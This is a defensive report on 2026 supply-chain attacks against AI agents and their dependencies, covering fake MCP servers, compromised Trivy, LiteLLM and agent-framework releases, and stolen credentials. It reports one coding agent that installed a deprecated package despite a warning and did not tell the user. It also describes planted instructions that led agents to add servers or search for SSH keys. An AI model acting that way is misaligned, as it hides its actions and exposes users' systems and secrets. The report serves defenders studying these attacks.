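In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported malicious MCP servers on GitHub. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that they posed as helpers for two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. A user had to copy a server from GitHub and connect it to an agent. When the agent started the server, a hidden task began without any planted instructions. In a test on Windows, the task downloaded an encrypted program about 18 seconds later, before the agent had called any tool. The malware stole data and replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard with the attacker's.

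Asking the user to approve each tool call would therefore have come too late. The user had in effect given approval by starting the server, which ran with all the user's permissions.

The attackers also faked the signs that developers use to judge a project. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts, and a bot had made nearly all the code changes. One of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, but Apiiro did not treat that sum as victims' losses and published no count of victims.

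### Deprecated servers and invented names

An agent can choose an unsafe package without an attacker's help. An agent asked to "set up a GitHub MCP" has to turn the request into an exact package name. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (November 2026) reports that Glow Labs examined transcripts of real coding sessions. In one session, the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic instead of GitHub's own server. The example server's repository warns that it will receive no more security updates.

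The study covered only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested such a deprecated server, so it doesn't measure how often agents do this. In 98% of these sessions, the server's name appears to have come from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for it.

The old servers have four serious flaws. The worst is in the server for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. A planted instruction can make it start any other program, even though the user approved only web browsing. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaws. The maintainers archived the repository in May 2025 and will not fix the flaws, but the deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025.

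Telling the agent to look up a package before installing it does not reliably help. In one session, the agent checked npm, got a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user. A check outside the model could block the install. Many agent programs already let a company run its own code before each action, and that code could look up a package's status or compare its name with an approved list.

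A model that fills in a package name from memory can also invent one. Usually the installation then fails. But if an attacker has guessed which name models tend to invent and has registered it, the agent installs the attacker's package. The model may be confident in both cases, and a package the attacker published yesterday will have no deprecation notice. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks. An approved list blocks both invented and deprecated names if a person looks up each name at its source before adding it.

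### The dispute over local MCP servers

To start a local MCP server, the client runs a command from its settings, such as `python myapp.py`, and exchanges messages with the program over standard input and output (STDIO). The official MCP libraries pass the command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If somebody replaces the command with one that deletes files, the client reports an error because no server answered, but only after the files have been deleted.

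In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a systemic flaw in Anthropic's design. OX had used it to run commands on six live commercial platforms, and its reports led to more than ten public vulnerability entries rated high or critical. OX also placed a malicious test entry in nine of the 11 MCP registries it tried. It mainly argues that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, inherit the behaviour from libraries they trust, so one change to those libraries would protect more people than thousands of separate repairs. In a technical companion piece, OX proposed that developers either define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list, or be required to set an option whose name warns that it allows unsafe commands.

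Anthropic declined. STDIO is meant to run the configured command, and Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking any command that comes from someone else. After the report, it updated its security guidance to urge caution with STDIO but did not change the protocol's behaviour, according to aicentral's *Logistics Around the Model*.

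Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, accepts OX's individual findings but rejects its description of them. Programmers' tools have long read commands from files and run them. Jupyter, a program for data analysis, starts its own components this way. Some project settings in the editor VS Code can run a command on the user's machine without approval, which is worse than MCP.

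Anthropic's position is reasonable when people edit the settings on their own computers, since they could run the same command directly. It is weaker for a shared online service, where a user might change a command that runs on the provider's machines. Letta AI, one of the platforms OX tested, offered only remote MCP servers on its website, but its software also accepted STDIO. OX altered a request and ran commands on Letta's own machines, where no one had the chance to approve or deny a file change. Letta's developers should have blocked this, but a warning in the library might have alerted them.

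A planted instruction can also bypass the approval that Anthropic relies on. The coding program Windsurf let its agent edit the file listing its MCP servers. OX showed that a malicious web page could make the agent add a new server, which Windsurf ran immediately without showing the user the change. Hirschberg agrees that this danger is new. Designers of such files assumed a person would read them before a program acted on them, but agents can now write them.

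OX's evidence also shows a weakness in its first proposal, a list of permitted commands. Flowise, a program for building agents, already had such a list, but it included `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages and, with the right option, any other command. The list therefore has to specify the permitted arguments too. The second proposal, an explicit warning, would take little work and break few legitimate programs, so Anthropic's refusal of it is harder to defend.

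The argument over approval came up again in October. The company Forever found that a page open in the built-in browser of VS Code or Claude Desktop could start a background script that read files outside the project folder. Microsoft and Anthropic declined its reports because the tools had already asked users whether they trusted the project. Forever's researcher Gal Weizman replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's.

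### Approving a description and checking it again

An MCP client downloads tool descriptions while it runs, and a server can change them after the user has approved a tool. The technology writer Mello quotes a researcher's warning that the protocol allows this without notice or renewed consent. A host can detect such changes with a hash. For the free currency converter that North's assistant uses, the procedure would be:

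1. A reviewer reads everything the converter tells the model about its tools.
2. The host computes a hash of that text and stores it with the approval.
3. Whenever the host receives the descriptions again, it computes a new hash. If the two differ, it withholds the tool from the model and shows the reviewer what changed.

Hirschberg recommends this approach for every file that can start a command. His model is `direnv`, a tool that loads a project's settings and asks for approval again after any edit. VS Code asks only once per folder, so a later malicious change runs without another prompt. Renewed approval works only if people read what they approve, so the host should show the changed lines and avoid asking when nothing has changed.

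A hash of the description detects changes to the text the model reads, but not to what the server does. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` could therefore add the blind copy without changing the description. A company can also pin the exact version of a local server's code, but it can't inspect a remote server's code. For a skill, the hash should cover every file in the package. Even then, it would not have covered the program that the Paperclip skills downloaded from the attacker's server, because the program was not in the package. The attacker could replace that program at any time.

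### Scanners and false alarms

Registries scan the components they list, often using language models to read the instructions. The results depend heavily on what the scanner counts as dangerous. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal flagged nearly 8% of the MCP servers it found on GitHub as possibly malicious, but its report, *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), acknowledges that careless programming can look the same. Snyk (2026), which sells security scanners, reported prompt injection in 36% of the agent skills it examined.

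Individual scan reports show how crude the rules can be. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *mdp* (2026), a scan result on skills.sh, failed a skill partly because it installed software from a personal account outside a list of trusted organisations. That rule might catch a lookalike account, but it also penalises honest developers who work alone. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *markdown-new* (2026) passed a skill that fetches any web page the user names, while noting that such pages could contain planted instructions. The pass is dated 19 February, and a later edit to the skill could invalidate it.

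Measuring how many malicious components a scanner misses and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake requires a collection that people have already classified by hand. The share of components it flags doesn't show either number. Because most components are probably harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong warnings than right ones. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 90 skills and wrongly flag 495, so about 15% of its warnings would be right.

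Trend Micro's researchers had a similar problem when they used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers for accidental flaws. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Hunt Them All* that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. Malicious components may be easier or harder to recognise than accidental flaws, and the figure doesn't account for flaws the AI missed. But the result suggests that a person or a further test should confirm a scanner's findings before a company acts on them.

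### Trial runs with dummy secrets

A trial run tests what a component does rather than relying on its description. The tester starts an agent on a disposable machine and leaves fake SSH keys and cloud credentials in the usual places. The agent then installs the component and carries out the tasks it advertises, while software outside the agent records which files are opened and which servers are contacted. If the component reads a fake key without a reason, or sends it anywhere, the tester can identify it as malicious without exposing a real credential.

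Zenity found the malicious Paperclip skills while running a large batch of skills this way. During the trial runs, it captured the downloaded program and watched it collect credentials. Similar runs would probably catch most of the year's other cases, such as the fake cryptocurrency servers, which started their malware within seconds. To catch `postmark-mcp`, the tester would need a dummy mail service that records every recipient, because that package stole emails without needing to read a key.

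A trial run reveals only what happens during the trial. A tester who asked the Paperclip skills to plan some work on a machine where Paperclip was already running might never have triggered the setup document. Malware can also be written to act only after a delay. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that offered to format and summarise text. After three tool calls, the server changed its instructions to the agent, telling it to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history. A tester who made only two calls would have approved the server, as would a host that compared hashes only at the start of each session.

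A review can't catch changes made after it. A thorough review of the Paperclip skills on 5 July would have found exact copies of legitimate skills. By the time they became dangerous, their growing install count would have made them look safer. Each new version therefore needs its own trial run, and the host has to compare hashes whenever it loads a skill or receives a tool's description.

Some malicious components will still pass, so companies should also limit what each one can reach. Running the cryptocurrency servers in a sandbox without access to the user's files or clipboard would have left them little to steal. An email tool is harder to contain because it needs access to the messages. The company's own mail gateway could compare the recipients of each outgoing email with those in the approved tool call, and hold any message with an extra address.

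## March to November 2026: compromised packages and how dependencies are tested

Between March and November 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Trivy (a security scanner), LiteLLM (a gateway to language models) and `agent-framework` (Microsoft's toolkit for building agents). They published them through the real projects' accounts, so a developer who checked the publisher would have found nothing wrong. The earlier `postmark-mcp` was a lookalike package that used a company's name but not its account.

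As with `postmark-mcp`, checks on tool calls don't help. If the invoice assistant's host program uses LiteLLM, which gives developers one interface to many companies' models, a malicious version can send North's payment token to a thief without any tool call. The developer may not have chosen LiteLLM, since several agent frameworks and MCP servers automatically install it as one of their own dependencies.

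### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy, which Aqua Security maintains, checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and publish new code. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers got into Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives that project's account of the incident. Together the two accounts describe a sequence of seven steps, each of which a different check could have stopped.

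1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub and took a token with wide privileges. A review of the job settings might have found the mistake, and a token without the right to change releases would have been much less useful.
2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but some old ones still worked. Revoking them all at once would have shut the attackers out. The replacement took a few days, and Mondoo (2026) points out that the attackers could have used a working token to copy the new secrets.
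3. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. They also redirected most version labels of Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made build step, to malicious code. A second person's approval for every release, and a ban on moving existing labels, could have prevented this if the stolen credentials couldn't switch those rules off.
4. LiteLLM's pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version and ran a compromised copy. Pinning Trivy to a hash would have kept the pipeline on a clean one.
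5. All of LiteLLM's jobs shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere. The scanner could read them. A separate environment for scanning, without those credentials, would have left it nothing to steal that could publish a package.
6. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. Short-lived upload permissions, issued only to the project's release job, would have left no lasting token for them to use.
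7. Developers who installed LiteLLM without pinning a version received the malicious code. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image did not, because that image pins its dependencies.

Aqua based its findings on its own investigation with an outside response firm. LiteLLM's leaders present their account of links 4 and 5 more tentatively, as their current understanding. If that account is right, the fifth link was the best place to break the chain, because a compromised scanner can't publish anything without publishing credentials, even if the attack method is new.

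LiteLLM also had some warning. Aqua published guidance for affected users on 20 March, and LiteLLM's publishing credentials still worked four days later.

The attack on Trivy's version labels shows that a label doesn't guarantee which code users get. A label on GitHub, called a tag, points to a commit, a saved state of the code, and anyone with enough permission can point it to a different one. For each tag, the attackers took Trivy's latest code, replaced one file, and copied the author, dates and message of the commit that the tag used to point to. The history looked normal at a glance, but the fake commits were unsigned, whereas GitHub had signed the originals. Some fakes were also dated 2021 even though they built on code from March 2026. The new file stole secrets before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

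Most of Aqua's report gives the number of moved tags as 76 out of 77, but one part gives it as 75. Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) reports that the malicious Trivy program was available for about three hours and the altered build step for about twelve.

### How long LiteLLM's bad versions were available

The credential stealer in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was hidden in the gateway code, so it ran only when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file that ran whenever Python started. That file probably gave the attack away. Integrity360 (2026) reports that it accidentally made the malware start copies of itself until a machine at the research company FutureSearch crashed at 11:48 UTC. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account closed the public GitHub issue about the problem as "not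 planned" and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the versions were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. That can't be right if FutureSearch discovered them 69 minutes after the first upload. NHS Digital (2026), the technology service of England's health system, reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that they may be affected. A company checking its records should use the longest of these windows, because searching a few more hours of logs takes little extra work.

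### Microsoft's agent-framework

An attacker published `agent-framework` 1.26.1 to PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI removed in about eight minutes, as TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports. Quarantining the first release had removed the malware but left the attacker able to publish. Freezing the whole project then would have prevented the second upload.

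Both versions used the same start-up trick as LiteLLM 1.82.8. Whenever Python starts, it reads files ending in `.pth` in the installed-packages folder. These files mainly tell Python where to look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* describes the second release's `.pth` file as a single line in a 23-byte file. The stealer could therefore run when a developer opened a code editor or started a test, even if no program used Microsoft's toolkit. The toolkit kept working because both releases still installed its genuine core.

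The code collected passwords and keys from environment variables, credential files and up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new credentials from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure can give a program on its machines a managed identity, which lets the program obtain short-lived tokens without storing a password, but Azure can't distinguish the program from a malicious package inside it. The stealer requested tokens for storage, the key vault and other services, and the second release also requested the identity tokens that GitHub issues to build jobs. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder concludes in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential".

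Nobody has confirmed that any of these services issued a token. The security company StepSecurity found only that the code attempted the requests. KBY Technologies reports that another company, JFrog, found that the request to Azure's build service was malformed and would have failed. The code could still have stolen tokens that were already in a build job's environment variables.

The number of victims is also unknown. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads based on the package's average download rate, so the real number could be higher or lower. One download by a build server with access to many projects could also matter more than a hundred by hobbyists.

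Microsoft hasn't explained how the attacker gained publishing rights. Researchers suspect that someone got into an account that had them, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). At the end of November the source repository was still closed, and Microsoft couldn't say when it would reopen, as ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports.

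Attackers had already published malicious versions of another Microsoft package, `durabletask`, on 19 May. In June, Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after attackers planted malware aimed at users of coding agents, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. StepSecurity (2026) traced the May and June attacks to the same contributor's account. A connection with the November attack is therefore worth investigating, but nobody has attributed that attack to a known campaign, according to ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*.

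### Pinning by hash

A lock file records the exact version of each dependency, which prevents a silent move to a newer release. If the developer enables it, the lock file also records the hash of each file to download, and the installer rejects a replaced file because its hash differs. For a GitHub Action, the developer can specify a commit hash instead of a tag, so an attacker who moves the tag does not affect that pipeline.

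A lock file that specifies `agent-framework` 1.26.0 makes the installer fetch 1.26.0, whoever publishes a later version. IT-Administrator therefore overstates the problem when it claims that lock files would not have protected users because the bad versions came from the genuine publisher. The protection would have failed only if someone had updated the lock file while a bad version was available. A lock file doesn't help a developer who pins a package that is already malicious, since a hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether it is safe.

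Pins have to cover indirect dependencies too. A project that pins its agent framework could still have installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 if the framework accepts any recent version of LiteLLM. A pinned program can also download another program while it runs, as the Paperclip skills did.

GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the tags that the attackers had moved, so the badge does not prove that a tag still points to its original code. Aqua thinks the attackers may have locked the releases after changing them, which would have prevented anyone from correcting the malicious version.

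### Waiting before adopting a release

A company can refuse any release younger than a set age and let others discover the problems. Some package managers have a setting for this.

Suppose a malicious release appears at 10:39 and PyPI removes it 40 minutes later. A company that always installs the newest version and builds its software once an hour has a 2 in 3 chance of installing it. With one build a day at a random time, the chance is 1 in 36. With a seven-day delay, the release would not become eligible for installation until six days, 23 hours and 20 minutes after PyPI had removed it. If the release had stayed up for three hours, as NHS Digital's figures suggest, the hourly builder would certainly have installed it, but the seven-day delay would still have blocked it with nearly as much time to spare.

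The short exposure matters because copied credentials can stay usable for weeks or months after a package disappears, according to the security company CloudSEK, quoted in Business Standard.

Suppose the new release fixes a serious flaw in the LiteLLM version the company already runs. The fix comes out at noon on Monday. Attackers use it to work out what the flaw was and begin exploiting the flaw at noon on Wednesday. Updating on Monday afternoon would protect the company from these attacks, but waiting seven days would leave it exposed for five days unless it can switch off the affected feature or block access to it.

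A company therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. A person should confirm the flaw with a source outside the project, read the code changes, try the release on an isolated machine, and then approve the hash of that one version. The project's own announcement is not enough, because an attacker who controls the maintainers' accounts can announce an urgent fix as well as close warnings.

A delay also fails if nobody notices the problem before it ends. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed up for three weeks, so a seven-day wait would only have postponed the infection. Waiting relies on someone else finding the bad release first. FutureSearch discovered LiteLLM 1.82.8 because it had installed it. But several security companies now examine new packages as they appear, and three of them caught the `agent-framework` releases, so bad releases could still be discovered even if every company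 using the packages waited.

Moved tags can also defeat a delay. Most of the tags that the Trivy attackers redirected belonged to old releases, and the fake commits had old dates. A rule based on the release date or the commit date would have treated code written that day as years old. The pipeline also has to pin the commit's hash.

### An internal mirror

A mirror is a company's own store of packages. If builds can install only from the mirror, the company can enforce its pins and its delay in one place, and developers can't bypass them. Paulsen recommends this as the first defence against attacks like the one on `agent-framework`.

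A mirror protects builds only if it holds only approved versions. Many mirrors are caches, which fetch whatever a build requests from PyPI and keep a copy. A cache would have passed on version 1.26.1, and might have kept supplying it after PyPI removed the original. Administrators need a way to delete a package from the mirror as soon as a warning appears.

Delaying updates until someone has reviewed them can work. For Aqua's own commercial product, developers keep a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the public version, and they review new code before adding it. Aqua says version 0.69.4 never got into the product. But someone has to review every update, and a company whose agent has several hundred dependencies can't read them all closely.

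### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package. An installer that uses one should do four things:

1. Compute the package's hash and compare it with the hash in the attestation.
2. Verify the signature.
3. Compare the source repository and build job with those the company expects for this package.
4. Refuse the package if the attestation is missing.

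The last step catches a common attack, in which someone uploads altered packages with a stolen token. In the `durabletask` case, the attacker built the packages on their own machine and used a stolen PyPI token. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* (2026) found no matching code on GitHub and no run of the publishing job on the day of the upload. Averlon describes the same pattern in `pantheon-agents`, another Python package, where the source repository was clean and only the files on PyPI were malicious. An attacker with only an upload token can't produce a genuine attestation from the project's build job, so a company that required one would have rejected packages uploaded this way.

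The attackers uploaded LiteLLM's bad versions directly as well. But LiteLLM was publishing with a fixed token at the time, so its releases probably had no attestations for users to require. Users could have compared the package with the source code. LiteLLM did this afterwards for 20 earlier PyPI releases and matched each one to its commit.

Since version 1.83.0, LiteLLM has signed its Docker images with its own key, and it advises users to take the public key from one fixed commit rather than from a tag. Checking the signature against that key would expose an image uploaded by an attacker who didn't have the private key.

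A valid signature proves where a package came from, but the package can still be harmful. In March, the attackers used Trivy's service account to start its release process, which published the malicious program. An attestation for version 0.69.4 would probably have been genuine and listed the right repository and build job, so an automatic check would have accepted the release. The attestation would also have identified the commit, so a careful reader could have inspected the code.

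Whether the `agent-framework` releases would have had a valid attestation depends on how the attacker gained access, which has not been explained. They would have lacked one if the attacker had only an upload token, as with `durabletask`, but would have had one if the attacker controlled the repository and its release job.

Short-lived publishing permissions have a similar limit. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publisher after the attack. With this system, a release job proves its identity to PyPI and receives permission to upload for a short time, so there is no lasting password to steal. But malicious code inside the release job can request the same permission, and `agent-framework` 1.26.2 contained code that requested GitHub's identity tokens for build jobs.

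### Inventories and scans for known flaws

An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component in a program and its version, including indirect dependencies. On 24 March, thousands of companies had to find out whether LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 had run anywhere on their systems. An inventory lets a company check this, but it doesn't prevent an infection.

An inventory of the programs a company is running now can miss a compromised package, because a build machine may have installed the bad version, had its secrets stolen and been deleted ten minutes later. LiteLLM published scripts that search an organisation's old build logs for the two compromised versions, which helps companies that kept no inventory of each build.

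Starting `pip`, Python's package installer, in an infected environment runs the stealer again, because `pip` is a Python program. This happens whether someone uses it to display the installed version of `agent-framework`, as ENTER.CO suggests, or to uninstall the package. StepSecurity advises isolating the machine before running Python at all. Checking the version in an inventory stored elsewhere avoids running the stealer.

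A scanner can check each component in an inventory against databases of known flaws and malicious packages. For example, OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026) records a version of the Python package `pyphetools` that stole credentials through a `.pth` file. But a scanner can't detect a flaw or malicious package until someone has recorded it, so it would have passed LiteLLM 1.82.7 when that version appeared. Scanners are mainly useful for finding old flaws, especially at a company that pins its dependencies and might otherwise leave them unpatched for years.

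### Installing on an isolated machine

A trial run with dummy secrets, like the one that exposed the Paperclip skills, can also test a package before it enters the mirror. The tester has to give any malware several chances to run, because malicious packages start it at different moments.

1. Install the package and list the files it added. A new `.pth` file needs an explanation.
2. Start Python without loading the package. This would have triggered LiteLLM 1.82.8 and both versions of `agent-framework`.
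3. Load the package and use its main features. LiteLLM 1.82.7 would have done nothing until the tester started the gateway.
4. Compare the recorded file and network activity with what the package needs to do.

Monitoring only the installation of a package is not enough. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported an attack on the AsyncAPI project's JavaScript packages in which the malicious code ran when a program imported an affected package.

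Testers should check each recorded destination for an exact match on a list of permitted ones, because attackers disguise their traffic. The malicious version of Trivy sent secrets to a misspelling of Aqua's own domain, and `agent-framework` labelled its stolen data as telemetry, the routine usage reports that many programs send. The list catches both, but a person skimming the log might not. The test machine should also imitate the cloud service that issues tokens, so the tester can see what the package does with a token.

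A short test, or one that imitated a build server, would have detected the credential theft but still missed a second program that the malicious Trivy installed on developers' computers. That program waited five minutes before contacting the attackers, and the malicious Trivy did not install it on GitHub's build servers. When Aqua first analysed the program, the address it contacted led only to a joke video, but two days later the attackers were using that address to distribute malware.

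Paulsen also advises companies to apply the same list of permitted destinations to their real builds, so that a malicious package can't send stolen data anywhere else. In the Trivy attack, if the attackers' server was unreachable, the malicious code tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the encrypted secrets there. This required a suitable GitHub token, but a list of permitted destinations may not block such an upload, because many builds need access to GitHub.

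### What each method would have caught

The table assumes that the company had each method in place before the attack and used it alone.

| Method | Trivy and LiteLLM | `agent-framework` |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Keeps the pipeline on a clean Trivy and users on a clean LiteLLM | Keeps builds on a clean version unless someone updates the pin that evening |
| Seven-day delay | Blocks the new releases of both, but may miss Trivy's moved tags | Blocks both releases |
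| Internal mirror | Blocks the bad packages if it holds only approved versions, but may not cover GitHub Actions | Blocks both releases on the same condition |
| Provenance attestation | Probably passes Trivy 0.69.4; catches LiteLLM's direct uploads only if the project normally issues attestations | Unknown, because nobody has explained how the attacker published |
| Inventory | Prevents nothing, but shows which builds used the bad versions | The same, without starting Python on an infected machine |
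| Scan for known flaws | Misses the bad versions until a database lists them | Misses both until a database lists them |
| Trial on an isolated machine | Probably catches Trivy and LiteLLM 1.82.8; catches 1.82.7 if the tester starts the gateway | Probably catches both the first time Python starts |

Pinning dependencies and delaying upgrades would have stopped most of the damage with little effort, and neither requires anyone to recognise malware. A small team should start with those two. Trials and provenance checks take more work, but unlike pinning, they give a company a reason to trust the next version it adopts.

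### When the scanner is the dependency

LiteLLM says it lost its publishing credentials through Trivy, a scanner it ran to make its releases safer. In the same week, researchers found that attackers had also compromised the GitHub Action for KICS, a scanner that checks the configuration files of cloud systems.

Teams tend to give scanners broad access because a scanner has to read everything it checks, but it doesn't need permission to publish the code. LiteLLM is splitting its pipeline into isolated environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of tests. A malicious scanner could then copy the source code, which is already public in LiteLLM's case, but not the publishing credentials.

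Pinning and delaying updates could leave a scanner without recent information about flaws. Companies usually avoid this by pinning the scanner program and updating it slowly, while letting it download a new list of known flaws every day. The list still comes from outside, but it is data rather than a program, so it is less likely to give an attacker control of the build.

Even when isolated, a compromised scanner could report that a malicious package is clean, and the company would then publish or install it with more confidence. For important releases, comparing the results with those of a second scanner from a different supplier can reveal a disagreement, although the second scanner is one more dependency to pin and isolate. LiteLLM has added zizmor, which looks for unpinned dependencies and exposed credentials in build settings. Zizmor should run under the same restrictions as Trivy, in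 an environment that holds no publishing credentials.

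## April to November 2026: stolen credentials and what rotation can stop

Keys that a malicious package has copied still work after PyPI deletes the package, so a thief may not need to break into the company again, as CloudSEK points out in ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* (2026). A login with a valid key also looks much like ordinary work, so security staff are less likely to notice. The thief keeps access until the key expires or its owner revokes it, or longer if they can get a new one.

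### The credentials around an agent

The invoice assistant relies on five kinds of credential.

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | How long it usually works |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Run a language model at the software company's expense | Until someone revokes it |
| User's OAuth access token | Act as the clerk, within the token's scope | Minutes or hours |
| Refresh token, which a client exchanges for new access tokens | Keep obtaining access tokens in the clerk's name | Days or months |
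| Cloud identity, which a cloud provider gives to a machine or program | Request tokens for storage, databases and other services | Each token lasts minutes or hours, but the machine can always request another |
| Tool server's own secret, such as a database password | Reach the service behind the tool, possibly for every customer | Until someone changes it |

Settings files are easy to steal because they are in the same place on every machine. Malware in an October 2026 release of LiteLLM searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to* (2026). Developers also put keys in environment variables, which malware on the same machine can often read. GitHub masks secrets in build logs, but the malware that attackers spread in March read the unmasked values from the build machine's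 memory (CloudSEK, 2026).

Logs can store secrets by accident. In March, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed a bug in its gateway: if a customer's own safety check returned a complete request, the gateway logged the request's headers, which could include API keys in plain text. Copies could also reach the customer's monitoring system, where anyone with access could read them. In October, as Help Net Security explains, LiteLLM reported that Claude Code sometimes put a user's GitHub token into a response. A gateway that records responses would therefore store the token too. The token was presumably already in the model's context.

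An attacker can use some gateways without stealing a credential. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan counted a hobbyist's test system the same as a large company's gateway, so it doesn't show how many valuable keys an attacker could have obtained.

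### The Vercel breach

Vercel, the cloud company that runs the skills.sh registry, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that began with an AI tool it had never bought. Context.ai had launched AI Office Suite in June 2025, with agents that could act in a user's other applications. The attack went roughly as follows:

1. In about February 2026, password-stealing malware infected Context.ai, according to Trend Micro (2026).
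2. In March, an intruder entered Context.ai's cloud environment and probably copied the OAuth tokens of some AI Office Suite users.
3. One of those users worked at Vercel, had signed up with a work account and had granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. The attacker used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and document system.
4. The attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account.
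5. From there, the attacker reached an internal Vercel environment and decrypted customers' environment variables.

Agarwal, of the security company Averlon, explains that an OAuth application stores its users' access and refresh tokens on its own servers so it can act on their behalf. A thief usually needs no password or second factor to use them, as with the tokens stolen at Mittwald. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) points out that Vercel's own settings let an employee grant such broad access. The criticism is fair because an administrator can restrict which outside applications employees connect to their work accounts.

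Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut the environment down. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. Shutting down the server that stores a token doesn't make Google reject the token. Context.ai was closing the product anyway, so it could have revoked every token the product held with little disruption to its users. That would have stopped the attack if the attacker had not yet used the token.

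Vercel encrypts all its customers' environment variables on disk, but its systems could still decrypt any variable that the customer had not marked as sensitive. The attacker was using those systems, so encryption didn't protect those variables. Vercel (2026) first identified a limited group of affected customers, then a few more accounts. It also found compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the breach. With outside help, it confirmed that nobody had altered its npm packages, and it closed the incident on 16 October.

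Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered the data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that the real group denied involvement.

Vercel warned customers that deleting a project or an account would not protect them. If a project contained a database password, the database still accepts that password after the project is deleted, so the customer has to replace the password at the database.

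### The credentials taken in March

In August 2026, the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock published analyses of the credentials stolen in the March attacks on LiteLLM and Trivy. The reported totals look inconsistent, mainly because they count different things.

CloudSEK reports more than 2,500 exposed companies and 434,000 exposed build pipelines. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) links 118,829 records of build runs to 2,488 company domains, which is close to CloudSEK's count of companies. The 434,000 is probably a number of files, because Hudson Rock counts 433,909 files in the 153-gigabyte archive, and Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes CloudSEK's data as coming from about 434,000 stolen files. The number of separate pipelines is probably much smaller, since one pipeline can also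 run many times, and CloudSEK lists 5,642 runs for the telecoms company Orange alone.

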